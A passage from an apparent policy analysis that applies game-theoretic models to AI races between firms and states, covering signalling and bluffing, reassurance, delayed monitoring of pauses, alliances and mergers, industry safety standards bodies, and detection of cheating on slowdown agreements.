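
A laggard that would accept 1 gains 3 if it can convince the leader that it needs 4. A laggard that really needs 4 makes the same claim, so the leader learns nothing from it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like this, which the speaker loses nothing by making. Fearon notes that cheap talk can sometimes affect bargaining, for example by showing a willingness to negotiate seriously. He also notes that the result changes if rivals deal with each other often enough to build reputations.

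Spending money to prove resolve may not work either. Suppose the leader would offer 4.5 to any laggard that convinced it. A determined laggard would gain only 0.5 more than by racing, so it would spend at most 0.5 on proof. A bluffing laggard would gain 3.5, so it could easily spend as much. To work, the proof has to cost the determined laggard less than it costs the bluffer. A large data centre might come closer to meeting this condition, because it is worth more to a laggard that would use it if the talks failed.

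A leader can bluff too. A laggard that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a prize it values at 10 will want 4 to stop. If the leader convinces it that its chance is only 10%, it will accept 1. States sometimes display new weapons to discourage rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples. But a display can also make a rival try harder, as Sputnik did.

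A state may hide its progress to avoid prompting rivals to start programmes of their own. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. A state may also hide its progress to get a better bargain later. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which states thought to be weak tend to arm in private for this reason.

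Secrecy can also lead a rival to underestimate its opponent. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thinks the army's policy of secrecy may have been partly responsible. Britain, Japan's ally, had a better idea of the army's strength. An AI project faces a similar choice between secrecy and showing its strength if the best proof of its progress would also show a rival how to catch up.

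Governments can also draw the wrong conclusions about a state's aims from a company's progress. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The same problem could arise if a company built advanced AI for purely commercial reasons. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability whether or not those beliefs are true. A government could attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a disarming first strike that was never technically possible.

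### How a leader can make its promises believable

A leader may want to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to attack the United States before it gets that AI.

Paying an upfront cost would do little to show that the US government has peaceful aims. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 30 to the United States, and dominating its rivals later would be worth another 50 to an aggressive US government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 30 to look peaceful, but the aggressive one would pay up to 80, so it would match any payment the restrained one would make. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever the aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted. Costs that the government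 must pay later regardless of its behaviour fail for the same reason.

A penalty that applies only if the government acts aggressively could work better. If the United States deposited 60 with a third party and would forfeit it by attacking its rivals' sovereignty, even an aggressive government would lose more than the 50 it stood to gain. A public promise could also restrain the government, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a sufficiently powerful country might no longer care what others thought of it.

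Patell and Guest point to two further problems. The "power shift" problem is that AI could make domination so valuable, or a country so rich, that any deposit agreed in advance would look trivial. The "type shift" problem is that aims can change, because a new government takes office or because the same leaders become more ambitious as their power grows. Even a perfectly honest signal of today's aims may therefore be a poor guide to the aims of the government that will one day control the AI.

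Inspection could reassure a rival more if it showed that the AI was unable or unwilling to help dominate other countries. The rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about and be confident there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. The rival would also need assurance about any weapons the AI helped invent and any later AI it helped build.

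Still, imperfect reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI could make domination possible, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power against the rival. The overall danger is 6%. If the rival would attack at anything above 5%, lowering the last figure from 40% to 30% would prevent an attack by reducing the overall danger to 4.5%. Regular diplomacy is mostly talk that binds no one, but it might make a difference of this size, and repeated contact can show whether a government's aims are changing.

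### When news of a stop travels slowly

Two projects may both want to stop without either being able to see whether the other has stopped. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms. Each firm's technology improves at a steady rate until the firm stops, and it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

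Two firms will eventually stop racing if each can see immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. Past that point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop, so either firm can stop first and be sure the other will follow. Competition can still take them further than a monopolist would have gone.

If the news is slow, the first firm to stop has to watch its rival pull ahead while the risk of disaster continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% per period and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 25%. Future profits lose value at 10% per period. Disasters arrive at a rate of one per period during the race. If a period is a year, there is a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so this is a very dangerous technology. With each firm's current profit set at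 1 a year, the formulas give the following values:

| What happens | Value to the firm if news takes two years on average | Value if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| The firm stops now and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

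If the news takes less than 15 years on average to arrive, stopping first is better than racing forever, and both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather the other stopped first, so they may wait for a while. Faster news shortens the wait because a firm gains less by waiting. If the news takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever can be an equilibrium.

The fifteen-year limit is very lenient, but it depends on the extreme danger in the example. If the chance of disaster in the first year is 42% instead of 63%, the limit falls to six years. Less dangerous technologies need faster monitoring because firms lose less by continuing to race.

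### When a rival might never stop

Each firm in that example knows that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might instead be a "crazy type" that never stops. A sane firm would behave the same way if it saw no danger or had nothing to lose from a disaster, so this is also a case of hidden aims.

With a two-year delay and the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

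- Below about 9%, both firms always race forever.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- Above 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be willing, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These low thresholds also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of disaster in the first year is 42%, both firms race forever unless each thinks the other is at least 44% likely to be willing to stop.

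Faster monitoring can discourage rival firms from stopping unless it is fast enough. Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can stop at once, because a firm that waited for proof would spend too long in a dangerous race. If the news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the delay is short enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, a willing rival would follow so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

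A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an understanding between two firms. This happens only if trust is already low, and only because each firm has to decide alone whether to stop. The risk is a reason to improve monitoring a lot or to build trust at the same time, not to keep rivals uninformed about each other.

The model does not allow a firm to stop and later restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could persuade firms to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing for longer.

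They also consider what happens if existing AI remains dangerous after development stops. A firm then weighs the profit from further progress against only the added danger, because stopping wouldn't remove the existing danger. Suppose another year of progress would add 0.1 to the yearly rate of disasters. If the existing rate is 0.1, a firm stops once further progress raises its profits by less than 50% a year. If the existing rate is 0.4, it keeps going until that figure falls below 20%, because it expects to have less of a future to protect.

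## Forming alliances and merging projects

Two rivals that both want to slow down may each wait for the other to go first. They could avoid this by working together or merging into one project with one set of managers. In the basic model, fewer projects usually mean a lower risk of disaster, but the model doesn't explain why any project would agree to merge.

### What allies pool and what they must divide

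Allies can pool computing power to train a larger model than either could alone. They can pool staff and research to avoid running the same experiments twice. They can also divide markets, for example with one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, although competition law usually forbids rivals from doing this.

Partners that win the race then have to divide what they win. Profits are fairly easy to divide, because each partner can own shares in a joint company. Control is harder to divide, because somebody has to decide when the AI is safe enough to release, who may use it and what it is for, and two partners with different aims can't both have the final word.

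A country that merges its project into an ally's gives its help during the race and may have little left to bargain with afterwards. This happened to Britain after it folded its atomic bomb programme into the Manhattan Project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent, but the agreement left the US president to decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off most British access to American nuclear secrets, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

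### A contest between three projects

Suppose three equal projects, A, B and C, compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses how much effort to spend, meaning money, chips and staff time, measured in the same units as the prize. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The example leaves out the risk of disaster, so no project gains by cutting precautions.

If a project adds a tiny amount ε to its effort, its chance of winning rises by ε*R*/*T*², where *R* is its rivals' total effort and *T* is everyone's. In equilibrium, this increase times the value of winning equals the cost of the added effort, ε.

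Without an alliance, if each project spends *x*, its rivals together spend 2*x* and the total is 3*x*. Then 2*x*/(9*x*²) = 1, so *x* = 2/9, or about 0.222. Each project wins a third of the time and nets 0.333 − 0.222 = 0.111.

**A and B ally, but must fight each other for the prize if they beat C.** In that second contest, each spends *x*, where *x*/(2*x*)² = 1, so *x* = 0.25 and each nets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Beating C is therefore worth only 0.25 to each ally, compared with 1 for C if it wins.

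Let *J* be the allies' joint effort in the first contest, *Z* be C's effort, and *T* be the total. An ally's marginal gain equals the marginal effort when 0.25*Z*/*T*² = 1, and C's does when *J*/*T*² = 1. So *Z* = 4*J*, *T* = 5*J*, and *J* = 0.04. C exerts 0.16 in effort and wins 80% of the time. Each ally nets 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.03, much less than it would get alone.

**A and B sign a binding agreement to split the prize equally, but choose their efforts separately.** Beating C is now worth 0.5 to each, so *Z* = 2*J* and *J* = 1/9. The allies win a third of the time, and each nets 0.333 × 0.5 − 0.056 = 0.111. They do no better than alone, because each ally bears all of its own effort but receives half of what that effort wins, and so leaves more of the work to the other.

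**A and B merge completely.** One management chooses their joint effort and counts the whole prize as its own. The contest is now between two equal projects, and each spends 0.25 and nets 0.25. A and B split their project's net gain, so they get 0.125 each.

| Arrangement | Chance that A or B wins | A and B each net | C nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 67% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Alliance, then a fight over the prize | 20% | 0.030 | 0.640 |
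| Binding equal split, separate efforts | 33% | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Full merger | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The merger is the only arrangement that leaves A and B better off, but only by 0.014 each. They also have little room to negotiate shares, because a project that would net 0.111 alone needs at least 44% of the merged project's 0.25. No deal is possible if A insists on more than 56%.

### Why outsiders may gain most

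C does nothing to bring about the merger, yet its payoff rises by 0.139, ten times as much as either partner's. C faces weaker opposition because A and B together spend only 0.25 after the merger, down from 0.444.

This makes mergers hard to start. Each of the three projects would rather stay outside while the other two merge, since it would get 0.25 outside and 0.125 inside. A project that believes its rivals will merge if it refuses should therefore refuse. If all three reason this way, nobody merges and each gets 0.111.

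The problem is worse with four equal projects. Each has a net payoff of 0.0625 alone, but if two merge, each partner's payoff falls to 0.056 while each outsider's rises to 0.111. Economists have found similar results for ordinary companies, where a merger can benefit rivals more than the merging firms.

The calculation assumes that merged projects are no more productive than separate ones. Suppose instead that after A and B merge, each unit of their effort counts as much as *k* units of C's. The merged project then nets *k*²/(1 + *k*)² and C nets 1/(1 + *k*)². If *k* is 1.5, A and B get 0.18 each and C gets 0.16. C loses from the merger only if *k* is more than 2. In the race with four projects, where the partners would otherwise lose by merging, a *k* of about 1.05 is enough to make the merger worthwhile for them.

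### When pooling pays

The economist Stergios Skaperdas concluded in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (1998) that two contestants benefit from allying against a third when their chance of winning together is greater than the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose each of three projects has a fixed effort of 1. If a side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its effort, two allies win 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. Even if they settle ownership by a fair lottery, each ends up with the prize 40% of the time, compared with 33% if all three compete alone. If the chance of winning is instead proportional to the square root of effort, the allies win 59% of the time and each ends up with the prize only 29% of the time.

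It isn't clear which case AI resembles. Allies that pool their chips can train a model that neither could train alone. But two teams that already know the same methods may gain little from working together, and large organisations can be slow to make decisions.

Joan Esteban and József Sákovics were more pessimistic in *Olson vs. Coase* (2003). In their model, players choose how much effort to make, and allies who win must then fight each other, as in the second row of the table. They found that, among three players, no two would want to form an alliance, whether the players differed in strength or in how much they disliked each other's victory.

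Real alliances do form, so this account must be missing something. In *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints* (2009), Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock suggested that the missing factor is players' often limited budgets. They found that limits of an intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile because they prevent allies from wasting the whole prize on a later fight with each other. AI projects face this kind of limit when they can't buy as many advanced chips as they want, although it may hardly constrain the richest projects.

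These results suggest that allies should settle who gets what before they win. Fearon's commitment problem makes that difficult, because the partner that controls the finished AI may no longer need the other.

### Allies with separate battles

Allies can compete for different prizes. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2026) studied two players that fight a common adversary in separate sets of contests. The players might be two AI companies with different customers, both competing with a third that sells to everyone.

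Each side divides its budget among its contests, and whoever spends more on a contest wins it. Suppose a player has a budget *b* for contests worth *v* in total, and the adversary spends *a* on the same contests. In equilibrium the player gets *vb*/(2*a*) if *b* is no more than *a*, and *v*[1 − *a*/(2*b*)] otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, a weak player has a budget of 0.4 for contests worth 12, and a strong player has 1.6 for contests worth 10. The adversary has a budget of 1. The formulas give these payoffs:

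| Alliance | Weak player | Strong player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Strong player gives away 0.69 of its budget | 6.5 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Weak player hands over contests worth 7.7 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 16.5 |

The strong player gives 43% of its budget to the weak player and still gains. Before the gift, the adversary spent 88% of its budget against the weak player and 12% against the strong one. Afterward, it needs its whole budget to fight the weak player, so it stops fighting the strong one.

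Giving away budget or contests alone helps both players only in some cases. Shah and Marden found that combining the two can help both in almost all cases. If the players care only about their combined total, all three methods are equally good.

The model fits a contest for existing customers better than a race to build AGI, where one project might win everything. In the model, the adversary sees the deal and responds optimally, and unspent budgets are worth nothing. A company that could sell its spare chips would give up more by donating them than it would in the model.

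### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A laggard's promise to assist the leader matters as much as its promise to stop. In the earlier public race, an agreement to be fully safe failed because the laggard could come back and overtake the leader. Doing so would be much harder for a laggard that had sent its staff and chips to the leader.

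The promise is weak because OpenAI decides when it applies. OpenAI can say that a rival isn't careful enough or isn't close enough to AGI, and to prove otherwise the rival would have to reveal its progress to a competitor. The charter also doesn't specify what OpenAI would receive in return, such as a say in how the AI was used. A company with investors to repay would probably insist on settling that first.

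OpenAI's charter, including the promise to step aside for another project, was still on its website in June 2026. But Altman published a newer set of principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) noted that they don't mention stepping aside. According to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, Altman instead predicts in them that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the guide to its work. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on the old promise.

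### Safety alliances between the leading companies

The leading US companies have so far worked together on safety while competing on everything else and keeping their own chips, models and profits. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety research and industry standards, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson dated the talks to July, when Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared the effort to the aviation industry,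 where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the group by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the group's tentative name but noted that her outlet had not verified the story. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

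李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed more details of the plan. The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this testing.

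Agreeing on a common safety standard would be a much looser alliance than a merger. Each company would still pay for its own effort and keep the whole prize if it won, so it would have the same reason to try to be first. But a common standard could still make the race safer. If every project in the basic model has to meet the same safety level, precautions slow them all equally, so the leader can be careful without being overtaken by a less careful rival.

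That works only for projects that meet the standard. 李 reported that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though they could come under the standard later if their models became capable enough. Chinese companies would be even harder to include. If an outsider is close behind, alliance members may reject any standard that slows them down much.

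The White House Accord has a wider membership, including Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But these standards are internal to each company, so one company's could be much weaker than another's.

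It is too early to tell whether either arrangement will change how the companies behave. Some of the allies also invest in and supply each other, so they have reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to safety. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new organisations that may not solve the problem.

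### Blocs of states and a single project

States could also ally to write common rules or to build AI together. The British government plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Britain has few leading developers and much less computing power than the United States or China, so it has little besides the presidency to offer such a coalition. OpenAI also called for international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, but argued that the United States should lead.

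Amodei's 2024 plan for an alliance of democracies went further, since its aim was to win the race and not only to regulate it.

The most ambitious proposals would replace the race with one project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of the institution's work.

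The contest model shows why the ban matters. If all the competitors merge, they no longer have to put effort into beating each other, and each of *n* equal members gets 1/*n* of the prize. A member that leaves to compete against the rest gets 0.25, however many there are. With three members, each gets 0.333 and has no reason to leave, but with five, each gets 0.2 and would do better outside. This assumes that the departing member can match the combined effort of the others. The United States or China might manage that but a small country could not, so the ban has to bind the members that could most easily succeed alone.

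The order in which the parties make concessions is also a problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. An AI leader that joined a merged project would similarly have to decide when to hand over its best models, and its rivals would have to decide whether to stop their own work before it did.

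### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build "radically transformative AI". Players play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the observations of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

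Cooperation was difficult and tended to happen when a government nationalised its companies or formed a partnership with them. The organisers found that nationalisation was easier in China and partnerships were easier in the United States. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they struggled to trust each other and often cheated. Companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments and then neglect it in private.

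Alliances usually followed national lines, with US companies joining the US government and Chinese companies joining China's. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the most important part of a deal was a guarantee that states with opposing ideologies would keep their independence. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory with this guarantee, which fits the earlier point about trading values.

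The games are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is. The designers built the game around a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. Players also face no real consequences for seizing Taiwan or breaking a treaty, and may do so to make the game more interesting. The findings rely on the memories and judgement of people who ran the sessions, including some who helped to create the game. Still, unlike players in the laboratory race described earlier, these players could talk and make agreements, and they often deceived each other anyway.

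### The case against alliances

A merger that makes the race safer could give too much power to whoever runs the merged project. Customers who distrusted the project would have nowhere else to go, and staff who thought it reckless couldn't leave for a more careful competitor. The project would also have no rival with the knowledge and motive to expose its mistakes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and published in November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on superintelligence.

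Looser alliances can shut out competitors too. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that it could look like "moat digging" when AI companies seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

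Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, but his complaint raises a problem that the contest model leaves out. In the model, C should welcome an alliance between A and B because they then compete less hard. But real allies may also write the rules that decide whether an outsider can sell its products, which gives the outsider reason to object. A test that OpenAI could easily afford might be too expensive for a smaller company and keep it out of the market, even if its models weren't dangerous. Giving outsiders and the public a say in the standards would reduce this problem but slow agreement.

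An alliance could also lead its rivals to race harder. When A and B merge in the three-project contest, C's effort rises only slightly, from 0.222 to 0.25, and total effort falls from 0.667 to 0.5. But suppose C thinks the merged project would use its victory to dominate everyone else, so that winning is worth 2 to C instead of 1. C's effort then rises to 0.444, twice its level before the merger, and total effort returns to 0.667. The merged project wins only a third of the time, and A and B net 0.056 each, half of what each would have got without merging.

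A rival alliance can leave every project better off, but enmity between the blocs can make the race more dangerous. Suppose four equal projects compete, two American and two Chinese. If the American projects merge, each partner's payoff falls from 0.0625 to 0.056. If the Chinese projects respond by merging, every project gets 0.125 because the two blocs waste less on competing. In the basic model, when no project knows its own or any other's capability, the risk depends on the number of projects multiplied by the enmity between them, so going from four projects to two blocs makes the race no safer if it also doubles that enmity.

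This objection applies more strongly to an alliance of democracies than to a merger of two companies in the same country. Beijing has little reason to care whether it faces Anthropic and OpenAI together or separately, but it would have good reason to fear a government-backed alliance whose stated aim was to make its opponents accept its terms. Such an alliance could reduce that fear by guaranteeing its rivals' independence before it wins, if it could make them believe the guarantee.

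## Keeping and breaking an agreement to slow down

How long a promise to slow down lasts depends on how much a project could gain by breaking it, how soon its rival would notice, and what the rival could do in response.

### How much a cheat can gain

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose in each round between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. AGI may arrive in any round. The country that builds it gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but both lose *c* if either was accelerating. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one-half, of building AGI first.

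If the countries choose only once, accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they can both hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 10. Accelerating raises the expected prize by 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than *c*, so both countries accelerate in a one-off game.

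Now suppose the game repeats until AGI arrives, and each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other does (a "grim trigger" in game theory). Leaving aside any profits before AGI, keeping the promise to slow down is worth 70 to each country. A country that breaks it gains 18 if AGI arrives in that same round, but loses 10 if AGI arrives later, because both countries will be accelerating by then.

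The promise holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 56%. At 5%, cheating is worth 70 − 10 + 0.05 × 18 = 60.9, which is less than the 70 from keeping the promise. At 80%, cheating is worth 74.4, so the promise fails.

An agreement is therefore most fragile when AGI looks close. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI is the same in every round and leave a changing chance to future work. If both countries expected the chance to rise past the dividing line, they would know the agreement would eventually fail, and the threat of a later race would do less to deter them from breaking it now.

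Profits before AGI can make an agreement to slow down easier or harder to keep. If two careful countries earn more in each round than two hurried ones, and AGI is far off, a country that cheats stands to lose many rounds of profit. But a large profit from accelerating alone gives a country more reason to cheat. Root's later RAND model, described earlier, gave a gloomier result for repeated play.

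### A safety threshold that moves

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can move at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold. A disaster can strike only while the most capable AI is above this threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Disasters then arrive at a rate λ, called the hazard.

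A pause does not remove the danger immediately. AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it gains and falls by β for each unit its rival gains. Future profits lose value at a rate of *r*. In the examples below, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold.

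Suppose two firms are level at the threshold, and each earns 1 per unit of time. If both slow to a speed of 0.5, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but they face a hazard rate of λ, so each firm is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ). Both firms are better off slowing down if λ is more than 0.5.

A leader that slows down alone gives up more. Moving at 0.5 instead of 1 cuts its profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so doing so is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 1. When the rival slows down too, its slower progress gives back 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This produces three regions:

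| Hazard in the example | General condition | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | λ > (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's choice depends on what it expects from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead in a race where the hazard rises with height above the threshold. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races from the start and 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the race then resumes. It therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level.

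The leader also loses its lead under pacing. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the laggard keeps racing until it catches up, and the two firms move together only after that. A leader that values being ahead for its own sake would find this hard to accept.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing becomes harder if firms wait too long to agree. At a hazard of 0.75, the formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other and above the threshold will pause only if safety work can catch up within about 0.085 units of time. Otherwise, they prefer to race despite the danger.

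### The threat to race forever

Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the first two regions, two firms can sustain pacing permanently by threatening to race forever after any breach, whenever both would rather pace than race. The threat is believable because, when the hazard is below 1, a firm whose rival always races would rather race too.

When the hazard is below 0.5, no threat can keep the firms pacing permanently, because a firm can always do better by racing. When it is above 1, a threat to race forever would not be credible, but the firms don't need one because a leader slows down for its own protection.

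A practical weakness of the threat is that it also hurts the firm that carries it out. After a breach, both firms would gain by forgiving each other and returning to pacing. But a firm that expected to be forgiven would have less reason to keep its word. A threat of shorter punishment is easier to believe, but a firm then loses less by cheating.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create danger.

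A cheat can then race for a time *L* before its rival responds. During that time it builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival races from then on. With the numbers above, cheating is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − *e*<sup>−(1.5 + λ)*L*</sup> × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)],

where *e* is the mathematical constant. The agreement survives as long as this is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing.

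At a hazard of 0.75, a firm that cheated would get 0.444 if it was never caught and 0.364 if it was caught immediately. The two firms can sustain pacing if the lag before cheating is caught is no more than 0.27. At a lag of exactly 0.27, the cheating firm would earn 14% more than in a level race for as long as the race lasted.

A unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. That gain multiplies the firm's profit by 7.4 if its rival's capability does not change. The discount rate and the hazard are per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh do not say how many months or years a unit lasts, so the table converts the results in two ways.

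| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | If a unit is one year | If a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 month | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 7 months | 6.1 years |

Neither conversion is realistic. If a unit is one year, profits a year from now are worth only 5% of profits today, and a hazard of 0.6 means a 45% chance of disaster in the first year of a race. If a unit is ten years, future profits lose value at 30% a year and the hazard is 6% a year, which is easier to believe. But a firm that races alone then increases its profits by only about 20% a year, which is slow for an AI company. The table therefore shows that a less dangerous race needs faster detection, but not how quickly inspectors must work. If everything in the industry happens ten times as fast, detection must too.

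Firms can sustain pacing at any detection lag when the hazard is above 1, but not even at a very short lag when it is below 0.5. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so fast detection makes an agreement possible without ensuring that the firms will reach one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten or remove the lag. But the evaluator would have to tell the rival what it saw, or the rival would have nothing to respond to.

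### Missed breaches and false alarms

A rival may also fail to notice a breach. The Anh Han, who co-ran the laboratory race described earlier, has worked with colleagues on race models in which a developer that cuts corners has some chance of being caught and then loses what it would have earned in that round. Abraham and colleagues cite related 2021 work by his group on how rewards, punishments and sanctions between rivals can promote cooperation.

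Applying a similar rule to the first table of careful and hurried projects shows how likely detection must be to deter hurrying. Suppose a project caught hurrying loses its whole payoff. Against a careful rival, hurrying is worth 54 and care is worth 45, so a 17% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Against a hurrying rival, hurrying is worth 30 and care is worth 9, so deterrence requires a 70% chance of being caught, leaving aside the chance that the rival is caught too. Weak inspection can therefore stop a project that only wants to exploit its rival, but not one that expects its rival to cheat.

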